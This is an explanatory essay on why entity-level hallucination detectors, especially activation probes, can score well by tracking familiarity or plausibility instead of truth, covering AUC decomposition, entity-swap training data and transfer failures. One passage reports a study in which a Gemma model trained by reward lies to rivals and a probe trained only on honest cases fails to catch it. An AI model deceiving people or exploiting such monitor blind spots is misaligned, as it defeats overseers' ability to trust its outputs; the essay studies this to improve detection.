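# Why entity-level hallucination detectors can score well without tracking truth

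## What an entity-level detector is asked to decide

Large language models sometimes write false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. An entity-level detector is a classifier that scores each name, date, place, number and citation in a model's text for how likely it is to be false or made up.

Such tools are still needed for newer models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, defined as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, so when the model lacked the right answer, it guessed more often than it declined. Rates vary widely between models, and Artificial Analysis'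 *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### From whole answers to single entities

Early detectors gave one verdict on a whole response, which is fine for a one-line answer, but longer text mixes true and false details. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) quotes a biography written by ChatGPT: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The date is right, but the town is wrong. The paper's dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 such biographies with about 120 labelled entities in each, and 15% of the entities are false. An average biography therefore has about 18 false entities and about 100 true ones. Labelling the whole biography false would be accurate but of little use to anyone trying to correct it.

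These are natural errors, meaning that a model produced them by itself. Other datasets contain errors that someone inserted by editing a correct text.

The unit of detection is the entity span, the stretch of text that holds one name, date, place, number or citation. In the sentence above, "March 9, 1941" and "Ramos Mejia" are separate spans with separate labels. Papers differ on what counts as an entity. Yeh and colleagues also include phrases such as "strategic thinking", while *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) keeps mostly to names, dates and citations.

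Detectors label entities, even though only claims can be true or false, largely for practical reasons. To check a claim, a system has to wait for the sentence to end, then extract the claim and restate it, and the restated claim no longer lines up with the original words. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so a detector can flag it while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this approach, which is that many factual errors are relational, meaning that they assert a false connection between real entities and no single entity is fabricated. For example, Ramos Mejia is a real town, and the error is only in naming it as this man's birthplace.

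Locating errors this finely is still hard. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people marked the false or unsupported spans. The best overall span-level F1 score was 0.52, where 1 means that the flagged words match the human labels exactly.

### Two meanings of "false"

The phrase "false or unsupported" is ambiguous. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on open-domain questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test of hallucination assumes some reference world, and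 that its designers should say which.

An entity-level detector is usually asked to judge either factual correctness (whether the claim containing the entity is true) or faithfulness (whether a supplied source supports that claim). *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes the two for question-answering datasets, where the source is a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under the factual rule, it counts as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. The rules agree on most answers but differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference leaves out. For example, if the reference is "Jon Fosse" and the model answers "Jon Fosse, the Norwegian playwright",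 the answer counts as hallucinated only under the faithfulness rule.

This happens often enough to make a benchmark unreliable. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 model answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with automatic ones. On the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, a GPT-5.4 judge with a faithfulness-style prompt flagged 110 answers that the human annotator had accepted and missed one error. With a prompt that stated the factual rule, the same judge wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. The two prompts also differed in structure, but a control with another judge, GPT-5-mini, suggested that the criterion was the main cause. Giving the faithfulness prompt the structure of the factual one did not detectably improve its labels, and condensing the factual prompt did not make its labels worse. Valjakka and colleagues point out that judging smaller units does not solve the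 problem, because someone still has to decide what makes each unit a hallucination.

From here on, "correct" means true of the world.

### Truth, knowledge and plausibility

Most people use "hallucination" to mean an error that looks plausible. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) treats incorrectness and plausibility as the two dimensions of the concept and tests them separately. It defines plausibility as confidence, so a response is plausible if it expresses no uncertainty. The paper's reason is that current models are fluent by default, so a fluency test would exclude almost nothing, whereas a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it.

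Researchers often conflate hallucination with uncertainty. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 said the two should be kept separate, but only four said their own work had done this. The confusion affects detectors too. When prompts invited models to admit ignorance, seven uncertainty-based detectors reacted most strongly to hedged responses, which had already warned the reader. Their scores averaged 0.57 for hedged responses and 0.42 for confident errors.

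Confidence is less helpful with single entities, because a name in the middle of a fluent biography seldom comes with a hedge. For entities, the useful sense of plausibility is how well a name or date fits what people would ordinarily expect in that context, whether or not the claim is true. Kim and colleagues measure a different quantity, but both are distinct from incorrectness.

Whether the entity exists and whether the model knows the relevant fact are also easy to confuse with truth. Knowing a fact here loosely means that training has left the model able to produce it. This differs from familiarity, which is how much the model has learned about the entity in general, and which researchers often estimate from how common the entity is in text. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) explains that an unknown entity may be just a short sequence of tokens that did not appear together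 in the model's training data, while a forgotten fact concerns a relation between entities, each of which the model may know well.

The table sets the four properties side by side. The knowledge column is a guess about a typical small model.

| Sentence | Entity exists | Claim is true | Model knows the fact | Looks plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
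| Preserved Fish was a New York shipping merchant | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature | Yes | No | Only if its training text is recent enough | Yes |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt | No | No | No fact to know | No |
| An invented article, credited to a "J. Smith" in a real journal | No | No | No fact to know | Yes |

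Preserved Fish was a real man, born in 1766, whose name looks like a mistake. The Murakami sentence, from Liu and colleagues, links a famous novelist to a famous prize that Jon Fosse won that year. Chicago is a different kind of error, which a model can make because Obama is strongly linked with the city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this an associated hallucination in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film.

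A detector that tracked truth would pass Preserved Fish and flag Murakami, while one that tracked plausibility would do the reverse. Both would give the same answers on the Honolulu and Freedstadt sentences, so they would score about the same on a test set made up mostly of such cases. How much of an entity-level detector's good score comes from the truth of the claims, and how much from the look and fame of the names? What kind of test can separate the two?

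### How a probe scores a span

Many entity-level detectors are probes. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest case, the linear probe, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

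*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations for one token, **w** holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Training adjusts **w** and *b*, but not the language model, until tokens inside false entities tend to score high and other tokens low. The formula has no term for truth, so the probe will use whatever in the activations separates the two sets of labels.

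An entity usually covers several tokens, so the detector has to combine their scores. Obeso and colleagues take the maximum over the span, because an error is often confined to part of it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Yeh and colleagues take the average instead. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the average is about 0.37, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the first method flags the entity. Taking the maximum also makes longer spans more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances to contain one high score.

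A detector of this type consults no outside evidence, so its score depends only on the text and on what the model and the classifier learned in training. For example, if a model's training text ends in the summer of 2023, its activations for "Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" would be the same whoever had won that October. The detector can therefore track truth only as far as what the model or the classifier learned matches it.

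Some evidence suggests that this ceiling matters in practice. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models caught a larger share of false sentences where they also gave more correct answers. Obeso and colleagues found that their detectors did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. They suggest that a large model may state true things that a smaller detector model lacks the knowledge to verify.

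### What the scores measure

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false entity scores above a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues got an AUC of 0.57 using only the improbability of each token, barely better than guessing. The best method they tried, which also takes context into account, reached 0.78.

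The AUC of 0.78 measures how well the method ranks false entities above true ones, but a user needs a threshold for deciding which entities to flag. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, only 38% of the entities the method flagged were false. AUC doesn't reflect this because it compares false and true entities in pairs, so it doesn't account for how rare the false ones are.

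Some researchers report recall at a 10% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags one true entity in ten, then measure the share of false entities it catches. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.87 on long answers and caught about 65% of the false entities at that setting. If it worked at the same rates on 1,000 entities of which 150 were false, the proportion in HalluEntity, it would catch about 97 of the false entities and wrongly flag 85 of the 850 true ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be mistaken.

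Both measures compare scores with labels, but neither shows why a false entity scored higher than a true one. In HalluEntity, 9% of the first six words of sentences are hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. A program that scored words higher the later they came in a sentence would therefore do better than chance without access to the facts. Word position is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't what they are meant to measure.

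## How a detector that ignores truth can still get a high score

Familiarity can be a much stronger shortcut than word position, which is fairly weak. Simple arithmetic shows how high a detector can score using familiarity alone.

Suppose a detector gives every unfamiliar entity the same high score and every familiar one the same low score. Suppose also that 80% of the false entities in a test set are unfamiliar, compared with 10% of the true ones. The table below shows the AUC calculation, which counts a tie as half a win.

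| False entity | True entity | Share of pairs | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | ½ |
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | ½ |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 |

AUC = 0.72 + ½(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.85

Flagging everything unfamiliar catches 80% of the false entities and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, so the detector's recall at a 10% false positive rate is 80%. The linear probe from Obeso and colleagues had broadly similar figures (0.87 and about 65%). A detector could therefore do about as well as their probe without any information about whether a claim is true, though this doesn't mean that their probe relies on familiarity.

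A detector that scores only whether an entity is familiar does no better than chance within either group. All unfamiliar entities get the same score, so every pair of them ties and the AUC is 0.5. The same is true of familiar entities. For example, the detector would give the same score to the true claim that Obama was born in Honolulu and the false claim that he was born in Chicago.

For any two-valued score like this one, the AUC depends only on the gap between the two percentages:

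AUC = ½ + ½(*f* − *t*)

Here *f* is the share of false entities that are unfamiliar, and *t* is the share of true entities that are unfamiliar. If familiarity is unrelated to truth, *f* equals *t* and the AUC is 0.5. If the two percentages are swapped, so that 10% of the false entities and 80% of the true ones are unfamiliar, the AUC falls to 0.15. All three cases use the same detector on different test sets.

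Scores with an AUC of 0.15 are still informative. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that reversing a score with an AUC of *a* gives one with an AUC of 1 − *a*, so reversing the detector here would bring its AUC back to 0.85. But the user would have to know in advance which kind of text was coming.

### Comparing like with like

The table is one case of a general rule. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, divide a dataset into groups and prove that

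AUC = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ · AUCᵢⱼ

where AUCᵢⱼ compares the false items in group *i* with the true items in group *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of all pairs that are of that type. (Their own examples concern credit and fraud, so "false" here stands for whatever the classifier is meant to find.) *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, uses the same breakdown for two groups. In Sudjianto and Liu's toy example, six items give an overall AUC of 0.89, although the classifier does no better than guessing inside one of the two groups.

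In the familiarity example, 74% of the pairs compare an unfamiliar entity with a familiar one, so sensitivity to truth within each group can have only a small effect on the overall AUC. Suppose a better detector still ranks every unfamiliar entity above every familiar one, but orders the entities within each group with an AUC of 0.7. Its overall AUC is 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.7, or about 0.90. If it ordered each group perfectly, it would reach 0.98, only 0.13 more than a detector with no sensitivity to truth.

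Medical statisticians usually correct for this problem by comparing sick patients only with healthy patients who share some characteristic, such as age, and then averaging the results. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for doing this, explains that each result is weighted by how common that value of the characteristic is among the sick. If we treat false entities as the sick patients, the simple detector's adjusted AUC is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

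An unadjusted score can also be too low. Suppose that half of the false entities and half of the true ones are unfamiliar, and that the detector again has an AUC of 0.7 inside each group. Familiarity alone now makes the detector rank a quarter of all pairs correctly and another quarter incorrectly, so the overall AUC is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. Familiarity no longer predicts the label, but it still shifts the scores, which hides part of the real signal. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) describes both effects for medical tests. A pooled result credits the test with any accuracy that comes from a patient characteristic, but it generally understates the test's accuracy when that characteristic is unrelated to the disease. A low score on a test set balanced for familiarity is therefore weak evidence that a detector has no sensitivity to truth.

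### The mix of errors

A simpler version of the rule applies when only the false entities fall into kinds. Keep the detector's scores and the set of true entities fixed, and let πₖ be the share of false entities that are of kind *k*. Then

AUC = Σ πₖ · AUCₖ

where AUCₖ is the AUC for that kind of error against all the true entities. The proof is short. A randomly drawn false entity is of kind *k* with probability πₖ, and if it is, it outranks a random true entity with probability AUCₖ. Adding up the cases gives the total.

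In the worked example, the detector has an AUC of 0.95 when separating unfamiliar errors from true entities, and 0.45 when separating familiar errors from them. An 80/20 mix of unfamiliar and familiar errors gives an overall AUC of 0.85, and a 50/50 mix would give 0.70. Whoever assembles the test set chooses this mix, often unintentionally.

Data from Cheang and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. They measured a person's popularity by Wikipedia page views, and page views alone had an AUC of 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.48 on associated ones. Of the 8,787 wrong answers they collected from Llama-3-8B, 84% were unassociated. With that mix, the identity gives page views an overall AUC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.68 if the two kinds were equally common. Both figures are approximate because each test used its own sample of correct answers. The calculation also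 requires the same score for both kinds of error, so it doesn't apply to the paper's probes, which Cheang and colleagues trained separately for each kind.

Doctors know this problem as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives who very likely aren't. The test would look better there than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

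The paper also works through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares hospital patients who have an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test catches 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the others. In a second study, which uses the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but 50% based on the second's. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it.

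A benchmark that contrasts well-known true entities with odd-looking false ones resembles the hospital study. There is also some direct evidence of a spectrum effect in hallucination detection. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) graded factual errors into three levels of severity and tested several scores computed from a model's internal states, all of which did better on the more severe errors.

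### When training labels cannot separate the two

So far we have assumed that the detector uses familiarity. A trained probe can also come to rely on a property other than truth if the two coincide in its training data. Jayabahu built a small game to study a case like this. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions. It should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the true bit from the model's activations, using only the conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other.

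With rivals they are opposites. Jayabahu tested the probe on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals and did so in every test case. The probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there to read. (That second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain.)

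In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986, so testing only in the familiar setting would not have revealed the problem.

If every false entity in a training set were unfamiliar and every true one familiar, a high score on similar held-out text would not show whether the detector had learned truth or familiarity. Real datasets usually contain exceptions, such as the 20% of false entities that are familiar in the worked example, and these can help a detector learn the difference. But a detector can get most of those exceptions wrong and still make few mistakes overall.

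### Three senses of "orthogonal to correctness"

Researchers sometimes call a score "orthogonal" to correctness, which informally means the two are unrelated. The word has at least three technical senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A detector ignores truth in the statistical sense if its score is independent of truth once plausibility is held fixed. This means that among equally plausible entities, true and false ones have the same distribution of scores. If familiarity is used as the measure of plausibility, the simple detector above meets this definition exactly, even though its scores are strongly related to truth over the whole test set. Researchers can test for this independence on ordinary labelled data if they have a good measure of plausibility. With a crude measure, entities grouped as equally plausible will still differ somewhat in plausibility, and those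 differences may look like sensitivity to truth.

In the experimental sense, a detector ignores truth if its score stays the same when only the truth of the claim changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a general version of this property. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to a factor if its output stays the same when only that factor changes. The paper mostly deals with factors that shouldn't matter. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" shouldn't affect a program that rates how positive a review is. Truth should matter to a hallucination detector, so invariance to truth would be a defect. The name substitution test, described in a later section, estimates the effect of truth on the score.

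Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that experimental invariance implies statistical independence, as long as the analysis holds the right background variables fixed. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose making a claim false raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8 for half of all entities and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 for the other half. True entities then have equal numbers of high and low scores, as do false ones, so the score is statistically independent of truth and its AUC is 0.5, even though changing the truth of a claim always changes its score. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence findings limits how often such changes occur.

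The geometric sense concerns directions. A linear probe's weights **w** form an arrow in the space of activations, and researchers often look for a second arrow **v** that stands for truth. If the two arrows are at right angles, their cosine is 0 and the probe is orthogonal to truth in this sense. It's tempting to conclude that the probe's scores are unrelated to truth, but this confuses the angle between two arrows with the relation between two sets of scores. The covariance of the scores **w** · **h** and **v** · **h**, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

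cov(**w** · **h**, **v** · **h**) = **w**ᵀΣ**v**

where Σ is the table of covariances between the activations themselves. Take a model with only two activations, each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.8 between them. Let the probe read only the first, **w** = (1, 0), and let the truth score be the second, **v** = (0, 1). The arrows are perpendicular, but **w**ᵀΣ**v** = 0.8, and since both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.8 too. Height and weight work the same way. They have perpendicular axes on a graph, even though taller people tend to be heavier.

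Two scores can also be uncorrelated when their arrows are not perpendicular. With the same activations, the arrow (−0.8, 1) is about 129 degrees from the probe's arrow, but its score has zero correlation with the probe's. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that, in three or more dimensions, knowing that two directions are perpendicular does not tell us whether their scores are statistically dependent.

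Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they interpret a classifier's weights. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses a correction by Haufe and colleagues, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix to give **a** = Σ**w**. In the two-activation example, **a** is (1, 0.8), so the score is correlated with the second activation even though the probe gives that activation zero weight.

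There are two further reasons for caution about angles. First, training doesn't fix them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that you can stretch or skew the space in which a model represents words, make a matching change to its representation of the context, and leave every prediction unchanged, though the angles generally change. Second, random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, as the blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains. With 4,096 activations, a common size, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically within about 0.016 of zero. The post also reports near-perpendicular directions for joy and sadness, which are opposites, and for made-up categories of unrelated objects.

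Geometry is more informative when **v** is the average activation of false entities minus that of true ones. Then **w** · **v** is the difference between the probe's average raw scores for the two groups, so the averages are equal if it is zero. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why this case differs from comparing two probes. A probe and a difference of averages change in opposite ways when the coordinates change, so their product stays the same, but the angle between two probes generally changes.

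*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses this more informative kind of geometry. It computes a correctness direction for each task as a difference of averages over fifty labelled examples. It finds that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer. The explanation is reasonable, because a direction from one task would then give similar average scores to right and wrong answers on another. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) similarly reports that its hallucination directions had an average cosine of 0.85 between two halves of the same dataset and 0.12 between different datasets.

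A nearly perpendicular direction can still be useful, because even a small difference in averages can separate two groups whose scores vary little. Equal averages also don't establish statistical orthogonality, because an opposing difference in plausibility could cancel out a real sensitivity to truth.

### Plausibility as evidence

Someone who builds detectors might reply that this isn't a problem, because if errors do tend to look unfamiliar or implausible, a detector that relies on those traits is using good evidence, as a careful human editor would.

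This is often right. Suppose again that 150 of 1,000 entities are false, and that the percentages from the worked example hold. The detector then flags 205 entities. A reader who checked them all would find 120 of the 150 errors, or 80%, while a reader who checked 205 entities at random would find about 31. A flagged entity has a 59% chance of being false, compared with about 4% for an unflagged one.

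Real data also give some support to the assumption behind the reply. Cheang and colleagues asked models for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, and sorted the people into three groups by page views. Llama-3-8B got 95% of its answers wrong for the least popular group, compared with 48% for the most popular. Veitch and colleagues make the related point about shortcuts in general that whether a dependence is "spurious" is a judgement that depends on the use.

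But the reply holds only while plausibility and truth stay related roughly as they were in the test data. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of Llama's wrong answers in the least popular group and about 29% in the most popular. Cheang and colleagues note that if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, such errors may be a substantial part of what users see. By the mixture identity, a detector that relies on familiarity would then do worse than it did on the benchmark, and it could do worse than guessing if the false names were on average more familiar than the true ones.

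The reply is also little help to a reader who cares about one text. In the example, all 85 of the familiarity detector's false alarms fall on true but unfamiliar entities, so they aren't spread evenly. In an accurate biography of Preserved Fish, where nearly every name might be obscure, the detector could flag almost all of them despite its 10% false positive rate. The 30 errors it misses have familiar names, which a reader is also less likely to question.

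## Training data made by swapping entities and the traces it leaves

Developers need thousands of labelled false entities to train an entity-level detector, and finding natural errors by hand is slow. Many instead use entity swaps, replacing an entity in a correct text with another and labelling the result false. Summarization researchers were doing this by 2019, and developers are still building new datasets this way in 2026. Swapping can create the kind of difference between true and false entities that the familiarity detector relied on, because a randomly chosen replacement often looks out of place.

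### How to make a false example

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, describe the procedure for news summaries. They wanted to test existing measures of factuality, but developers who train detectors follow much the same steps. In shortened form, one of their sentences reads: "Irish Taoiseach Leo Varadkar met Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau in Dublin." (The Taoiseach is Ireland's prime minister.)

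1. A tagging program finds the entities and gives each a type. "Irish" and "Canadian" are nationalities, "Leo Varadkar" and "Justin Trudeau" are people, and "Dublin" is a place.
2. A script picks one entity, say "Irish", and draws a different one of the same type. Drawing from the source article might give "Canadian", while drawing from a pool of all the entities in the corpus might give "French".
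3. The script inserts the replacement, so the sentence now begins "French Taoiseach Leo Varadkar".
4. It labels the sentence false and records which words it changed, which also gives a label for the exact span.

Researchers call an error intrinsic if it misuses something in the source, and extrinsic if it adds something the source doesn't contain. "Canadian Taoiseach" is therefore an intrinsic error, and "French Taoiseach" is an extrinsic one.

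Swapping entities doesn't always work. Gabriel and colleagues tried to insert one entity error into each of 500 one-sentence BBC summaries and succeeded for about 59% of them. A swapped sentence can also be labeled as an error when it is still true. This would happen if the script replaced "Dublin" with "Ireland", which a tagger also treats as a place.

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used a looser rule for FactCC, a classifier that compares each sentence of a summary with the source article. The rule put people, places and institutions in a single group, so any of them could replace any other. In one example, the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a reader can tell is wrong without seeing the article.

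### Traces on one sentence

Same-type swaps are less obvious but still leave traces. The words "French" and "Taoiseach" hardly ever occur together, because the title is Irish. A reader who knows the word can spot the error without knowing who Varadkar is or whether the meeting took place. A replacement can also come from the wrong period. If it is drawn from every person in a news corpus, Trudeau might be replaced with Winston Churchill, who belongs to another country and century. Enda Kenny, who was Taoiseach just before Varadkar, would fit the sentence in nearly every way but still contradict the article.

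Another trace is a jump in surprise. A language model gives each possible next token a probability *p*, and the surprise of the token that appears is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. If a model gives "Trudeau" a probability of ½ after "Canadian Prime Minister Justin", that name has a surprise of 1 bit. A random surname with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have about 13 bits. The jump doesn't always fall on the edited word. "French" is an ordinary way to start a sentence, so in a model that reads from left to right, the surprise jumps only at "Taoiseach", while the label marks "French" as the error.

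Natural errors often lack this trace because models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability. This may partly explain why token improbability alone had an AUC of only 0.57 on the natural errors in HalluEntity.

Swapping can also change how common the names are. Gabriel and colleagues draw from a list of unique entities, so a name that appears once in the corpus is as likely to be drawn as one that appears a thousand times. Suppose 50 famous people account for half of all mentions of people in a corpus, and the list contains 1,000 people. About 95% of the inserted names would then be obscure, compared with 50% of the original names. By the formula from the previous section, a detector that only checked whether a name was famous would have an AUC of ½ + ½(0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.73. Drawing names in proportion to how often they appear would remove most of this difference.

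### How swapped errors differ from a model's own

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) sorted errors by hand to see whether synthetic ones resembled those of real summarizers. They used one-sentence BBC news summaries from the XSum dataset and longer news summaries from CNN/DailyMail. For synthetic errors, they followed the FactCC recipe, which includes negations and swapped pronouns as well as swapped entities and numbers.

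The real errors varied greatly by dataset. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a leading summarizer at the time, were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of summaries contained an error, and most of these errors came from shortening or merging sentences badly. One summary said two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The article mentions the islands, but the summary connects them to the boys' condition incorrectly. The synthetic data contained few errors of this type, and nearly all of those came from swapped pronouns.

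Real errors may also look more plausible than random swaps. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) had people label 800 replies from a chatbot based on GPT-2, and distinguished "soft" errors, where the wrong entity resembles the right one, from "hard" errors, where it doesn't. If the right answer is the film director Christopher Nolan, Steven Spielberg is a soft error and Joe Biden is a hard one. Extrinsic soft errors were the most common kind, appearing in 9% to 16% of replies, compared with 3% to 10% for extrinsic hard errors, depending on how the researchers sampled the chatbot's text.

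Das and colleagues then built a collection of synthetic datasets called FADE, with a separate set for each kind of error. To make a soft error, their program ranks entities of the same type by how well their recorded facts match those of the original, then takes the best match. To make a hard error, it takes the worst. In a third set, it can replace a person with an organisation, such as Nolan with Warner Bros. The best classifiers they trained had these scores on held-out data. (F1 combines the share of errors that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right.)

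| Replacement | F1 for locating the entity | F1 for flagging the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similar entity of the same type | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Dissimilar entity of the same type | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Entity of a related type | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The most common real error was therefore the hardest to detect. We'd expect this if the classifiers relied partly on plausibility, but the sets also differ in other ways. About 97% of the altered replies in the dissimilar set contained several edits, compared with 4% in the similar set, and a classifier has more chances to flag a reply with several errors. The related-type set also had the largest share of altered replies, which tends to raise F1.

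### From edited errors to natural ones

FactCC was a clear advance when it appeared. Kryściński and colleagues built it by training BERT, a small language model, on about a million examples generated from CNN/DailyMail articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on true and false items, so guessing gives 50%. FactCC scored 74% on 503 sentences from real summaries, while versions of BERT trained on existing datasets for fact-checking and logical inference scored 52%.

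Goyal and Durrett later trained three classifiers on synthetic, FactCC-style edits. All three did very well on new edits of the same kind. They did about as well as FactCC on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, but barely better than guessing on real XSum summaries.

Probes have a similar problem. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-13B to detect responses containing anything the supplied text didn't support. The tasks were news summaries, dialogue about a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions written from a list of attributes. For each task, they trained some probes on errors that people or programs had introduced and others on errors in the model's own output, then compared the two.

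The table shows results from both studies. The first two rows give balanced accuracy for the whole range of classifiers, and the other three give F1 for the best type of probe.

| Task | Trained on edits, tested on edits | Trained on edits, tested on natural errors | Trained and tested on natural errors | Guessing on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (Goyal and Durrett) | 95–96% | 72–77% | – | 50% |
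| XSum (Goyal and Durrett) | 94–96% | 51–54% | 66–79% | 50% |
| News summaries (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The last column helps interpret the F1 scores, because random guessing can score well when errors are common. In the dialogue data, 70% of the model's own responses contained an error, so a transfer score of 0.83 is only a little better than guessing. The restaurant probe was nearly perfect on edited data but no better than guessing on natural errors.

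Probes trained on natural errors transferred unevenly to edited data, scoring 0.90 on dialogue and 0.94 on restaurant data but only 0.17 on news summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different labelling instructions may explain the low score, since the edited summaries came from another team's dataset.

A more recent probe, called Approach A, also did poorly in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which compares twenty-two detection methods. For each response, a program makes a corrupted copy by swapping an entity, altering a number, flipping a negation or making a fourth kind of edit called a "boundary violation". The method then averages the activations for each version and trains a small neural network on the difference. The subtraction cancels much of what the versions share, such as the topic, and leaves mainly the effect of the edit. On RAGTruth, a corpus of model-written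 responses labelled by experts, all twenty-two methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

Every method failed there, so training on edits can't be the whole explanation. But Approach A has its own weakness, because it doesn't use whether the original response was correct. In four of the study's six corpora, half of the responses are hallucinations. Corrupting a false response usually produces another false response, so the network can learn from the pair which version a program edited, but not how true responses differ from false ones.

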